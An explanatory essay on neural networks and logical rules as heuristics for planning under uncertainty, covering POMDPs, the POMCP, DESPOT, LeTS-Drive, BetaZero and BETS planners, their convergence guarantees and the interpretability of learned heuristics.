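# Neural Networks and Logical Rules as Guides for Planning under Uncertainty: Interpretability and Guarantees

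## Why does an agent that plans under uncertainty need a heuristic?

Planning under uncertainty means choosing actions when their outcomes are uncertain and some of the relevant facts are hidden. A rover looking for interesting rocks faces this problem, and so does a car driving among pedestrians. Before each action, many planning programs simulate possible futures in a model of the world and compare the results. There are too many futures to simulate them all, so the program needs a heuristic, an approximate policy or value estimate that it uses to decide where to search first. Engineers have long written heuristics by hand, but they can also learn one from data, either as a neural network (a large numerical function whose parameters come from training) or as a set of logical rules such as "sample a rock if it is probably valuable". Researchers who favour rules argue that networks are hard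 to interpret and guarantee little, while symbolic representations make learned decisions more transparent and trustworthy. To judge that argument, we need some idea of what a heuristic does inside a planner and what "interpretable" and "guarantee" could mean there.

### Hidden states and beliefs

The simplest model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has states S, actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent, the program that acts, sees the current state. A policy assigns an action to each state, and its value is the expected discounted return, the average of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … over all the ways events could unfold. With γ = 0.95, ten points received twenty steps from now are worth about 3.6 points today.

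In practice, an agent rarely sees the whole state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a survey of methods by which agents learn policies from experience, starts from the general case, in which the agent keeps an internal state, uses a policy to choose actions based on it, and updates it after each new observation. The MDP is the special case in which the observation reveals the whole state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) removes this assumption and adds a set of observations Z and a function O(s′, a, z), the probability of observing z when action a has led to state s′.

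An agent in a POMDP has to base its choice on everything it has done and observed so far, and that record grows with every step. A probability distribution over the possible states, the belief, can replace the record without any loss, as Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, explain. A policy for a POMDP therefore maps beliefs to actions. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

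b′(s′) = η · O(s′, a, z) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action. The factor O weights each probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Much of the research relies on the same two test problems. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2012; conference version 2004) introduced one of them, rocksample, which models a rover on a scientific mission. The rover moves on an n by n grid with k rocks, and it knows where the rocks are but not which are valuable. Sampling a valuable rock earns 10 points and leaves the rock worthless. Sampling a worthless rock loses 10 points, and driving off the eastern edge earns 10 and ends the task. Each rock also has a check action, which points a noisy long-range sensor at the rock and returns "good" or "bad". In Ross and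 colleagues' version, the reading is correct with probability (1 + 2^(−d/d₀))/2, where d is the distance to the rock and d₀ is a constant. The reading is therefore always correct at the rock itself and only slightly better than chance from far away.

Suppose the rover starts with a belief of 0.5 that a rock is valuable, and its sensor is right 80% of the time at the rover's current distance. After one good reading, Bayes' rule raises the belief to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. A second good reading, with an independent error, raises it to 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.941. The expected reward of sampling at belief p is 10p − 10(1 − p), so it rises from 0 to 6 to about 8.8.

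A second check does not always help the rover. Before that check, the probability of a good reading is only 0.68, and sampling after one is worth 8.8 points on average. Otherwise the belief falls back to 50% and sampling is worth nothing. The average is therefore 0.68 × 8.8 = 6 points, the same as sampling without the second check, and the lost step makes it slightly worse. If the rover instead makes its second check at the rock, where the sensor never errs, it samples only in the 80% of cases in which the rock is valuable. That is worth 8 points, or 7.6 after one step of discounting. Planning with hidden states requires looking ahead because the value of a check depends on what the rover would do after each possible reading.

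The other test problem, pocman, is a version of the video game Pac-Man in which the player cannot see the whole maze. Silver and Veness introduced it in 2010 in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. The agent collects food pellets in a maze of 17 by 19 cells while four ghosts roam and chase it when they come near. At each step it receives ten bits of information: whether it sees a ghost in each of four directions, whether it hears one, whether it feels a wall on each side, and whether it smells food. The agent loses a point at every step, gains 10 for a pellet and loses 100 if it dies. The problem has about 10⁵⁶ states. Later authors have changed the game's rules. *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs* (Meli, Castellini and Farinelli, 2024), which learns logical rules for both problems, gives 1 point for a pellet and 1,000 for clearing the maze, so its pocman scores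 are not comparable with the older ones. *POMDPs for Autonomous Science Exploration* (2026) extends rocksample with a sensor that returns up to 50 continuous measurements at once.

### Why exact planning is out of reach

The dependence of each choice on later choices has an exact form, Bellman's equation:

V*(b) = maxₐ [ R(b, a) + γ · Σ_z P(z | b, a) · V*(b′) ]

Here V*(b) is the best achievable value from belief b, R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward, and b′ is the belief that follows from action a and observation z. Computing the left side requires V* for every belief that could come next, and for every belief after that. A search H steps deep has up to |A|^H · |Z|^H sequences of actions and observations to consider. Rocksample on a 15 by 15 grid with 15 rocks has 20 actions and three observations ("good", "bad" and none), which makes 60¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁷, sequences of ten steps.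 Excluding impossible pairs, such as a move that returns a reading, still leaves nearly 3 × 10¹⁵. In pocman, four actions and 1,024 observations give about 7 × 10¹⁰ sequences after only three steps. Meli and colleagues report that the agent may need some 85 steps to finish.

No clever algorithm is likely to remove the difficulty. The fully observed problem can be solved in polynomial time, but Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the partially observed one is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and almost certainly beyond polynomial time. They also showed that an agent most likely cannot act optimally with efficient computation at each step, even after unlimited preparation. Both results concern finite horizons; with an infinite horizon, the problem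 is undecidable. Approximation is also hard in general. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk showed in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that, unless some widely held conjectures of complexity theory are false, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the optimum.

These are worst-case results, and particular problems can be much easier. One way to take advantage of this is to plan only for the agent's current belief. An offline planner computes an action for every possible belief before the agent starts, which can take hours and must be repeated when the task changes. An online planner searches for the next action during execution, carries it out, updates the belief and searches again. It needs far less computation in total, but it may have only a second for each decision. Ross and colleagues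 suggest computing a rough policy offline and using it as a heuristic, so that the online search doesn't have to look as far ahead. Two online planners, POMCP and DESPOT, have become standard, and most of the work on learned heuristics builds on them.

### POMCP: averages from random simulations

Silver and Veness designed POMCP (partially observable Monte-Carlo planning) to need only a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward. POMCP represents the belief as a collection of particles, each a complete guess at the state. If a rock is valuable in 50 of 100 particles, the belief that it is valuable is 50%. To update the belief, POMCP runs particles through the simulator and keeps those whose simulated observation matches the real one. After a good reading from the 80% accurate sensor, about 40 of the 50 "valuable" particles and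 about 10 of the other 50 survive, so the belief rises to about 80% without an explicit Bayes' rule calculation.

To choose an action, POMCP grows a tree of possible histories from the present moment. Each simulation draws one particle and starts at the root. As long as it stays inside the tree, it picks the action a that maximises

V(ha) + c · √( log N(h) / N(ha) )

where V(ha) is the average return of earlier simulations that took action a after history h, N(h) counts the visits to h, N(ha) counts how often a was the choice there, and c is a constant. This is the UCT formula (upper confidence bounds for trees). Its second term is a bonus for actions that the search has seldom tried. Suppose that after 100 visits, "sample" has an average of 6 from 60 tries and "check" an average of 4 from 10 tries, with c = 10. The formula gives about 8.8 for sampling and 10.8 for checking, so the next simulation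 tries the check, although its average is lower.

When a simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, POMCP adds it and starts a rollout, in which a simple default policy chooses the actions until further rewards hardly count. POMCP then uses the total return to update the averages at every node the simulation passed through. When time is up, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root, ignoring the bonus. The node that matches the real observation becomes the root of the next search.

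When rollouts are purely random, their average returns are at first a poor guide to which action is best. A random rover wanders, samples whatever it happens to stand on, and seldom makes use of a check. Silver and Veness therefore use a heuristic to define a set of preferred actions, and rollouts choose only among these. The heuristic also guides the search tree, where each preferred action at a new node starts with ten imaginary visits and a very high return, while the other actions start with no visits and a very low value. This is known as soft guidance because the other actions stay available in the tree, whereas hard pruning would remove them from the search. In rocksample, the heuristic is a logical rule written by a person. It prefers to sample a rock that has produced more good readings than bad, and to drive east once every remaining rock has more bad readings than good.

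In pocman, heuristic knowledge and tree search partly replace each other. A simpler program without a tree, which ran random rollouts for each action and took the one with the best average, scored about 130. Adding preferred actions raised its score to 230. The tree search scored 260 without preferred actions and more than 300 with them. The heuristic therefore added 100 points without the tree and roughly 40 with it.

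### DESPOT: closing the gap between two bounds

*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) searches the same tree differently, by fixing the random events in advance. Its planner, whose name stands for determinized sparse partially observable tree, draws K scenarios, each consisting of a start state from the belief and a list of random numbers. For a given action sequence, those numbers determine every outcome and every sensor error. The search considers all actions but only the observations that occur in some scenario, which reduces the tree from about |A|^D · |Z|^D nodes at depth D to |A|^D · K. Most of the experiments used K = 500.

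For each belief in the tree, DESPOT keeps a lower and an upper bound on what the agent can achieve from there. The lower bound comes from running a default policy through the scenarios, since the agent could always follow that policy. The upper bound comes from an optimistic assumption, such as that the agent will see the true state from now on. The search follows the action with the highest upper bound, then the observation whose gap between bounds most exceeds its share of the target gap. It adds new nodes there, updates the bounds back up to the root, and repeats until the gap at the root is small enough or time runs out. It then returns the action with the highest lower bound.

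In a small example that ignores the exit reward and all other rocks, a rover stands on a rock that it believes has a 50% chance of being valuable. The default policy is to drive east, which collects nothing, so the lower bound is 0. A rover that knew the rock's true value would sample only if it was valuable, so the upper bound is 5 and the gap is 5. DESPOT then expands the root. Sampling at once is worth 0 on average. Checking the rock first is worth at most 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, and driving away and returning is worth even less, so the upper bound drops to 4.75 and the search explores checking next. One level deeper, sampling after a good reading earns 10 and driving on after a bad reading earns 0. This raises the lower bound for checking to 4.75 and closes the gap, so further search could not change the decision for these scenarios.

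A plan can fit the sampled random outcomes too closely. Ye and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty λ from a plan's estimated value for every node it contains, so a larger plan is preferred only if its estimated value rises by more than the added penalty. With this penalty, they can prove that the result is close to the best small policy.

DESPOT uses heuristics in its default policy and its upper bound. Meli and colleagues call good task-specific heuristics a crucial requirement of the method and a major limitation where domain knowledge is scarce. The rocksample experiments only partly support this. Ye and colleagues used a very crude default policy there, "always move east", which can never earn more than the 10 points for leaving the map. With one second per step, DESPOT scored 21.75 on the 11 by 11 grid and 18.64 on the 15 by 15 grid. POMCP, with a more sensible hand-written rule,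 scored 18.10 and 12.23 in the same tests (Silver and Veness had reported 20.01 and 15.32 for it). So a planner can do well with a poor default policy. But DESPOT also had an upper bound from the solution of the fully observed problem, which is itself a well-informed heuristic.

### A policy, a heuristic and a decision

In the debate about networks and rules, people often conflate a policy that acts alone, the same policy used as a heuristic inside a search, and the action the search finally picks. When the policy acts alone, the agent does whatever it suggests. When the policy serves as a heuristic, it only affects which futures the planner simulates, and the search may pick a different action from the one it suggests.

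Meli and colleagues illustrate their notation with a rule that the rover can sample a rock if it believes with more than 60% probability that the rock is valuable. Suppose the rover is at a rock that it believes is valuable with 65% probability. If the rule acts alone, the rover samples the rock, for an expected reward of 3. If the rule is a heuristic under soft guidance, the planner simulates sampling first and most often, but it also simulates checking the rock first, finds that this is worth 0.95 × 6.5, or about 6.2, and chooses to check. Under hard pruning, the planner would consider only sampling and miss the better action.

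Silver and Veness measured a difference of this kind in the game of Battleship, where the agent fires at hidden ships on a 10 by 10 grid. Their preferred actions exclude cells that cannot contain a ship. POMCP with this knowledge sank all the ships more than 25 moves sooner on average than a policy that chose at random among the preferred actions without search. In Rocksample on an 11 by 11 grid, a one-step search that used rollouts with the hand-written rule but built no tree scored 8.70, while full POMCP scored 20.01.

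Anyone who assesses a heuristic therefore has to say which of the three they mean. A proof about a network that acts alone does not apply to a planner that only consults the network. Similarly, a person who understands the 60% rule perfectly would have predicted the wrong action for the rover at 65%.

### The claim and the two words it rests on

In their review of earlier work, Meli and colleagues write that neural networks yield "hardly interpretable heuristics, thus providing scarce guarantees about the learned behavior". They add that a network may lead the search to explore bad policies if its training data are incorrect or too poor. They think symbolic and logical formalisms could make AI systems more interpretable and so more widely accepted.

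"Interpretable" can mean that a person can trace how a decision came from the belief, predict the decision for a belief that has not yet occurred, or correct the system by finding and changing the part that caused a bad decision. The 60% rule allows all three as long as it acts alone. A person can see why it fired at 65%, tell that it will not fire at 55%, and raise the threshold to 80%. A larger system may allow some of these without the others. With two hundred readable rules, it may be hard to foresee which one will apply. An operator with long experience of a network may predict its choices in familiar situations without being able to explain any of them. Meli and colleagues link interpretability to how they construct their rules. The features are concepts that people use, such as distance or the probability that a rock is valuable, the learner looks for the rules with the fewest conditions,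 and a user can set how much the planner relies on them. They concede that the shortest rules may be less accurate. These are sensible reasons to expect that people will understand the rules, but whether they do is an empirical question.

"Guarantee" is the more ambiguous term, because it covers proofs of very different things. Some proofs bound a policy's value. Smith and Simmons prove that the policy from their offline planner HSVI (heuristic search value iteration) has a value within ε of the optimum at the initial belief, where the user chooses ε. Others show convergence. POMCP finds the optimal action if the search continues without limit, but this doesn't establish how good its choice is after one second. Others concern safety, either with certainty (the agent never enters a forbidden state) or with a stated probability (for example, the chance of entering one within 100 steps is at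 most 1%). All these proofs are relative to a model, so a proof about a simulated rover applies to the real one only as far as the simulation is accurate.

An agent can have one kind of guarantee without the others. Near-optimal play, for example, can be quite unsafe. If a pocman agent earns 1,000 points for clearing the maze and −100 for dying, then to maximise its score it should accept a one in five chance of dying when the gamble otherwise clears the maze at once, since the average is 780 points. A rover that always drives straight to the exit is certain never to sample a worthless rock, but it also misses every valuable one.

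The weakest part of the claim is the word "thus", which derives the lack of guarantees from the lack of interpretability. HSVI is a counterexample, because its policy is unreadable but has a proven bound on its loss. It stores the policy as a set of vectors with one number for each state, and in the largest rocksample problem that Smith and Simmons solved, every vector has more than 12,000 entries. The 60% rule is as readable as a policy can be, but that doesn't show how well or how safely it performs. Rules learned from poor runs can also mislead a planner, just as networks trained on poor data can. Meli and colleagues rely on soft guidance to protect against bad heuristics, but soft guidance is a property of the search and can also be used with a neural heuristic.

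## What happens to a planner's guarantees when a neural network guides it?

Given a correct model and enough time, POMCP and DESPOT are each guaranteed to end up with a choice close to the best one. Meli and colleagues write that neural heuristics provide scarce guarantees. For a planner, the question is whether adding a network removes the guarantee the search already had. That depends on where the network's output enters the search and how the search uses it. LeTS-Drive, which adds networks to DESPOT, comes with a theorem, but BetaZero, which adds them to a Monte Carlo search similar to POMCP's, does not.

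### LeTS-Drive: learning to drive from a planner

*LeTS-Drive* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2019), short for "learning from tree search for driving", steers a simulated car through crowds of pedestrians whose destinations it cannot observe. A planner that searched over steering and acceleration together had too little time at 0.3 seconds per decision, and unguided it reached the goal within two minutes in only 77% of drives. A simpler planner, which fixes a path and then plans only the acceleration along it, succeeded in nearly all drives. Cai and colleagues trained two networks on recordings of the simpler planner. The policy network gives each steering angle and acceleration a probability, and the value network predicts the reward still to come. Both networks then guided the search over steering and acceleration together.

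In about 1,000 drives per method, the policy network acting alone collided in 1.2%, the planner it had learned from in 0.5%, and the guided search in 0.2%. The planner therefore had roughly five collisions and the guided search two, too few to establish much about which is safer. The guided search was more clearly faster, reaching the goal in 30 seconds on average, compared with 43 for the other two.

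Cai and Hsu (2021), in *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving*, turned this into a loop. The guided planner drives, its decisions and value estimates become training data, and the improved networks go back into the planner. The networks receive images of the traffic now and at three earlier moments, together with the lanes and the car's recent speeds. The policy network gives probabilities for nine actions, each of which combines a lane decision (left, keep or right) with accelerating, holding speed or braking. On its way down the tree, the search picks the action that maximises

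u(b, a) + c · π(a | x) · √( N(b) / (N(b, a) + 1) )

Here u(b, a) is DESPOT's upper bound for action a at belief b, π(a | x) is the network's probability for a given the recent history x, and N counts visits as in POMCP. Early in the search, the upper bounds are uninformative and the network's probabilities largely determine the choice. With more visits, differences between the bounds begin to outweigh these probabilities.

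The planner searches D steps ahead and uses the value network's estimate for the rest, rather than following the tree to a distant horizon H. This reduces the tree from about |A|^H · K nodes to |A|^D · K. With nine actions, stopping five steps earlier makes the tree about 59,000 times smaller.

Cai and Hsu trained the system in a simulation of Meskel Square, an intersection in Addis Ababa, with 110 vehicles and pedestrians and no traffic control. Training took about 20 hours and 300,000 recorded decisions on a machine with four graphics processors. In tests with new crowds, the unguided planner came within a third of a second of a collision in 1% of time steps. With networks trained in the loop, the near-miss rate fell to 0.57%. On two maps not used in training, an intersection in Shanghai and a highway in Singapore, it fell from 0.81% to 0.49%. Part of the improvement came from slower driving,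 at 2.74 metres per second in Meskel Square instead of 3.53, but the total reward, which penalises slowness, still rose.

Search can largely make up for a poor policy network, as one variant shows. The network in this variant learned from the rewards of the simulated world instead of copying the planner. When it acted alone, it drove too aggressively and earned on average about 36,000 points less than the planner it guided. A single collision at full speed reduces the reward by 36,500. Yet the planner did almost equally well with this network and with the much better one that had copied the planner. Cai and Hsu think the weaker network helped because it spread its probabilities more widely, which made the search explore more.

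### Clipping the network's values

In the 2019 version, the value network's prediction simply replaced DESPOT's lower bound. If the network predicts too much, the "lower bound" lies above the true value, and the reasoning behind DESPOT's guarantee fails. Cai and Hsu repaired this. At each new leaf, their planner also computes the ordinary bounds, a lower bound l₀ from simulations with a default policy and an upper bound u₀ from a hand-written optimistic estimate. It then clips the network's value v to the interval between them:

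v̂ = min( max( l₀, v ), u₀ )

For the rover on a rock with a 50% chance of being valuable, DESPOT's initial bounds were 0 and 5. Clipping turns a prediction of 9 into 5 and a prediction of −3 into 0. It leaves a prediction of 2 unchanged, although the correct value is 4.75. The search then updates the two bounds and the learned value by averaging over observations and taking the maximum over actions. Neither operation can change their order, so the learned value stays between the bounds at every node. Once both bounds reach 4.75, the learned value must also be 4.75, whatever the network predicted.

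This only helps if the bounds actually meet, and a bad policy network could keep the search away from the branches that would bring them together. LeTS-Drive therefore regularly runs trials that ignore the network and follow the highest upper bound, as plain DESPOT does. An earlier proof had shown that such trials close the gap at the root after finitely many steps, no matter what the search does in between. Cai and Hsu combine this with DESPOT's own error bound. Their theorem states that, if planning time is unlimited, the policy π̂ on which the planner settles satisfies

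V_π̂(b₀) ≥ V*(b₀) − ε(K)

with probability at least 1 − τ, for any τ between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. The error ε(K) depends on τ and on the problem, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√K as the number of scenarios K grows. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many scenarios.

The theorem does not depend on the quality of the networks and would hold even if their outputs were random. The guarantee comes from DESPOT, and clipping and the periodic trials keep the networks from breaking it. Cai and Hsu's planner is near-optimal despite imperfect heuristics, as they claim, but only in the limit that the theorem describes.

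A car with 0.3 seconds per decision has to act before the bounds meet, so a bad network can still lead it to choose a poor action. Suppose that when time runs out, the search has placed the value of braking between 4 and 6 and the value of overtaking between 0 and 10. DESPOT takes the action with the highest lower bound, so it brakes, which is worth at least 4 in the sampled scenarios. LeTS-Drive takes the action with the highest learned value. If its network is too optimistic and gives overtaking a learned value of 9, the car overtakes, even though overtaking may be worth 0.

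The theorem also assumes that the planner's model is correct. In this model, distracted road users continue blindly along their routes and attentive ones avoid collisions optimally. If real drivers behave differently, a plan can be near-optimal in the model and bad on the road. Cai and Hsu list model error as a limitation, and they tested only in simulation. Finally, the theorem concerns value and does not limit the probability of a collision. The planner may accept that risk if the expected gain in speed is large enough.

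### Do poor training data lead the planner astray?

Meli and colleagues cite Cai and Hsu to support their warning about networks trained on poor data. The support is only indirect, because Cai and Hsu did not vary the quality of the training data. They write that large model errors may make the learned values inaccurate and so harm the planner, but add that the version most exposed to such errors worked well in practice.

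The closest thing to a test is an experiment with clipping switched off. The planner became too optimistic, seldom slowed down during training, and had more near misses throughout. So an inaccurate value network can make a planner worse. But the remedy changed how the search used the network and left the heuristic as opaque as before. The aggressive policy network is evidence in the other direction, because the search corrected most of its mistakes. The warning is plausible, but this citation doesn't support it well enough.

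### BetaZero: replacing hand-written heuristics

*BetaZero* (Moss, Corso and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method of AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, to problems with hidden states. Its network receives a summary of the belief, made up of the mean and standard deviation of each state variable over the particles, whereas LeTS-Drive gives its networks a short history of the traffic. In rocksample, the summary is roughly the rover's position and, for each rock, the estimated probability that it is valuable and a measure of the uncertainty. The network returns a probability for each action and an estimate of the value.

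Training alternates between search and learning. In each of 50 rounds for rocksample, the planner plays 500 simulated episodes. The network then learns to predict the returns that followed each belief and to reproduce the search's action preferences at the root. These preferences combine each action's visit count with its estimated value, because visit counts alone are unreliable after a short search.

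During planning, the value estimate replaces rollouts, and the policy has two functions. When the search adds an action to a node, it draws the action at random according to the network's probabilities. Among the actions added so far, it then picks the one that maximises

Q(b, a) + c · P(b, a) · √N(b) / (1 + N(b, a))

where Q is the average return so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P is the network's probability, which is called the prior. This is AlphaZero's selection rule.

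Moss and colleagues compared BetaZero with DESPOT and with two newer planners that have no learned parts, AdaOPS (a relative of DESPOT) and POMCPOW (a relative of POMCP). They also ran LeTS-Drive with the belief summary as its network's input. They tested the planners on rocksample and on LightDark, in which an agent on a line must stop close to the origin but can measure its position well only near a light. In the harder version of LightDark, the light is ten units away, so the agent has to walk to the light and then back. The table gives average returns over 100 episodes.

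| Planner | Rocksample, 15 × 15 | Rocksample, 20 × 20 | LightDark, light at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaZero | 20.15 | 13.09 | 16.77 |
| BetaZero's policy network alone | 10.96 | 2.03 | 13.74 |
| LeTS-Drive | 11.22 | 9.68 | 4.08 |
| AdaOPS | 20.67 | 11.66 (crude bounds) | 5.22 |
| DESPOT | 18.44 | 0.00 (crude bounds) | 0.43 |
| POMCPOW | 11.14 | 10.22 | 0.68 |

On the smaller rocksample grid, BetaZero was no better than AdaOPS, which takes its upper bound from the solution of the fully observed problem. With 20 rocks, that solution takes too much computation, so AdaOPS and DESPOT had to use a crude fixed bound. BetaZero's advantage is therefore largest where good hand-made heuristics are missing. In a mineral-drilling problem, BetaZero scored 10.67 and POMCPOW 9.43, but the standard errors were above 2, too large to tell which planner is better.

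Training took about 95 minutes for the smaller rocksample grid, two hours for the larger one and more than six hours for mineral exploration. It needed a high-end graphics processor and 50 parallel processes on two other machines. AdaOPS needed seven seconds of preparation for the smaller grid. Moss and colleagues concede that the training may be unnecessary where known heuristics work well.

In LightDark, BetaZero failed to learn the task at all when it added new actions to the tree at random instead of according to the network's probabilities, even though the task has only three actions. It also needed the standard deviation of its estimated position, because an agent that knows only the average can't tell whether it should go to the light first.

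Moss and colleagues do not prove a theorem like Cai and Hsu's. We have to go back to the proof for POMCP to find out which guarantees might still hold for a planner of this type.

### When does the search try an action that the network dislikes?

Silver and Veness proved that POMCP's value estimates converge to the optimal values as the number of simulations grows, provided that the particles represent the true belief and the constant c is suitable. The average error at a history with N visits shrinks in proportion to log N / N. This result depends on how the search chooses actions inside the tree and holds for any rollout policy, although bad rollouts can delay convergence for a very long time. Rollouts supply the first estimates at the edge of the tree. As the tree grows, later simulations pass through the same histories and choose actions by the UCT formula, so the early rollouts make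 up a shrinking share of the averages.

Choices inside the tree are different, because the search gets no information about an action it never tries. The UCT formula divides by the number of tries, so an untried action has an infinite bonus and the search tries it first. The logarithm in the formula also grows without limit, so the search returns to every action again and again. AlphaZero's rule multiplies the bonus by the prior, so the search may no longer return to every action.

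Suppose there are two actions and c = 1. The network favours an action whose value is 0.5. The other action is in fact better, but the search gives it the value 0 until it has tried it, and the network gives it the prior P. After N simulations, all of which took the favoured action, the search tries the better action only if

P · √N > 0.5 + (1 − P) · √N / (1 + N)

The left side is the score of the untried action, and the right side is the score of the favoured one, whose bonus is very small by now. If P = 0.01, √N has to reach about 52, so the search first tries the better action after about 2,700 simulations. If P = 0.001, √N has to reach about 502, which takes about 250,000 simulations. If P = 0, the left side stays at zero and the search never tries the better action. With the UCT formula and the same c, the search would try it about 25 times within the first 2,700 simulations, even if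 every try returned 0.

These waiting times are long compared with practical simulation budgets. In rocksample, BetaZero ran 100 simulations per decision. With c = 1, an action would need a prior of about 6% to be tried even once. Moss and colleagues set c to 50, which cuts the wait for an action with a 1% prior to about 110 simulations, still slightly more than 100. The search also has to add an action to the tree before it can select it. With the settings for the smaller grid, the search draws a candidate at practically every visit, so an action with a 1% prior has a 63% chance of entering the tree within 100 visits, and an action with a 0.1% prior has a 10% chance.

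This calculation does not depend on what produced P. A logical rule used for hard pruning sets P to zero for every action it does not recommend. If the best action is among them, the planner loses its convergence guarantee, even if the rule is easy to read. A network whose probabilities are always positive keeps this part of the guarantee, as does the soft guidance that Meli and colleagues use for their rules in POMCP.

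Planners from 2026 illustrate both cases. *REBA* (2026) guides its search with a symbolic heuristic, an automaton learned from beliefs, and gives the recommended actions a bonus that fades to zero, so that the search still explores everything in the limit. Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Embedding Tree Search*, use a neural heuristic and mix its probabilities with a uniform distribution:

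ρ(a) = (1 − m) · u(a) + m · π(a)

Here u gives every action the same probability, π is the network's policy, and m sets the network's share. With 25 actions and m = 0.9, no action can have a prior below 0.004. In the example above, an action at this minimum would first be tried after about 16,000 simulations, so the uniform part preserves the guarantee as the number of simulations grows without bound but offers little protection in a short search. At the root, their planner (BETS) ignores the prior and tries all actions equally often. In each round, it starts every action from the same sampled state with the same random numbers, so that chance distorts the comparison less.

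However, BETS uses the prior again when it chooses an action. It takes the action with the largest value of ρ(a) · exp(Q(a)/τ), where Q(a) is the estimated value and τ is a constant, here called the temperature. With the same 25 actions, if the network puts all its probability on one action, the planner takes another only if its estimated value is higher by more than about 5.4τ. Unless τ is very small, the network's preference can therefore override the search's estimates even after unlimited simulation. A guarantee for the search does not automatically extend to the decision, so one has to check every place where the planner uses the heuristic.

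Learned values raise a similar problem. If the tree ends after D steps and a network estimates the value of everything beyond, an error of size e at the leaves can shift the estimate at the root by up to γ^D · e. With γ = 0.95 and D = 4, an error of 10 points at the leaves can shift the root estimate by about 8 points, and more simulations of the same depth will not reduce this error. LeTS-Drive avoids this in the limit because its bounds eventually determine the value. A planner without bounds would have to search deeper to reduce the error.

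### Errors that search leaves in place

A guarantee that holds only in the limit allows serious mistakes before the limit is reached, and the best-known examples come from the game of Go. KataGo, which combines AlphaZero-style search with a neural network, plays far better than any human. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) showed that an opponent trained to exploit KataGo could beat it in almost all games, even though amateurs could beat that opponent. KataGo typically failed to detect that a large circular group of its stones was in danger. More search made the attack harder but did not reliably stop it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested several defences, including further training against such attacks, but newly trained opponents could still win.

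In Go, the program has access to the whole board and a perfect model of the rules, so neither hidden information nor a wrong model can explain these defeats. The network misjudged certain positions, and the search did not go far enough ahead to correct the errors. Search therefore doesn't repair every network error, even in a very strong program. We can't infer from these defeats how common such errors are in ordinary planning, because the opponents had learned to look for weaknesses, whereas the rocks in rocksample are not placed to exploit the rover's weaknesses.

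Errors can also arise without an opponent, when the network's input omits something important. Solinas and colleagues give an example with two cells that may each contain an object. In one belief, exactly one cell is occupied, and each is equally likely to be the occupied one. In the other, both cells are occupied or both are empty, with equal probability. Each cell has a 50% chance of being occupied under either belief, so the means and standard deviations are identical. An action that earns a reward only if both cells are occupied is worthless under the first belief and may be excellent under the second. A network that receives only BetaZero's summary must give the same output for both beliefs, no matter how much data it is trained on.

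BETS replaces the summary with a learned vector from which a second network can generate possible states. Solinas and colleagues compared it with BetaZero and DESPOT in pocman, where a ghost may be in one of several corridors and the average of its possible positions may be inside a wall. In a medium-sized maze, BETS scored 78.1, DESPOT 54.2 and BetaZero 40.9. In the large maze, BETS scored 79.0, BetaZero 69.9 and DESPOT 60.5. Solinas and colleagues had to choose BetaZero's settings for pocman themselves, since Moss and colleagues had given none. But their explanation is also supported by a separate test, in which value networks predicted the return more accurately from the learned vector than from means and variances, even when the means and variances came from 16 times as many particles.

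Another way to keep more of a planner's theory is to build it into the network. Offline planners such as HSVI represent the value function as the maximum over their stored vectors, which makes it convex. *Neural Value Iteration* (2025) keeps this form but replaces each vector with a neural network that computes its entries when needed, so the planner can handle state spaces for which the vectors would be too long to store. Much of the theory of exact planning depends on the convex form, but the form alone does not make the learned values accurate.

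A guarantee that holds only in the limit may mean little in practice, as results on the 20 by 20 RockSample grid show most clearly. DESPOT's choices provably approach the optimum as time and scenarios increase, but with only crude bounds it scored 0.28 in Solinas and colleagues' tests. The policy network of BETS has no such proof, yet it scored 13.91 alone and 14.97 with search. In LightDark with the distant light, adding search lowered the score from 13.88 to 13.01. Solinas and colleagues suspect that the search there was too shallow and mostly compared noisy value estimates, while the policy network had averaged out the noise during training.

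## Why are a network's decisions hard to read, and how far can they be explained?

LeTS-Drive's theorem holds whatever its networks compute, but an engineer cannot use it to explain why the car overtook at a particular moment. Anyone who has a trained network's file can look up every number and repeat every multiplication, but it is hard to connect those numbers with things that people have words for, such as a rock that is probably valuable. Researchers have made more progress on this than the phrase "hardly interpretable" suggests, although their best evidence comes from games in which the player sees the whole board.

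### Where the opacity comes from

A network computes its output in layers. Each layer is a list of numbers, called activations, and each activation is a weighted sum of earlier ones, passed through a simple function such as max(0, x). Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the output's error, and nothing in this process keeps a piece of knowledge in one place. The 60% rule, by contrast, has a single threshold that a person can find and raise. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines AlphaZero's chess network, which has 20 layers of 16,384 activations each, or about 330,000 numbers for each board position.

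A single activation in a network may not represent any concept. Suppose that two activations in a rover's network equal p + q and p − q, where p and q are the probabilities that two rocks are valuable. The network can recover both probabilities from these activations, since half their sum is p and half their difference is q. But each activation depends on both rocks, so a person who inspects them one at a time won't find one that means "rock 1 is probably good" or "rock 2 is probably good". A real layer can mix many quantities this way across thousands of activations.

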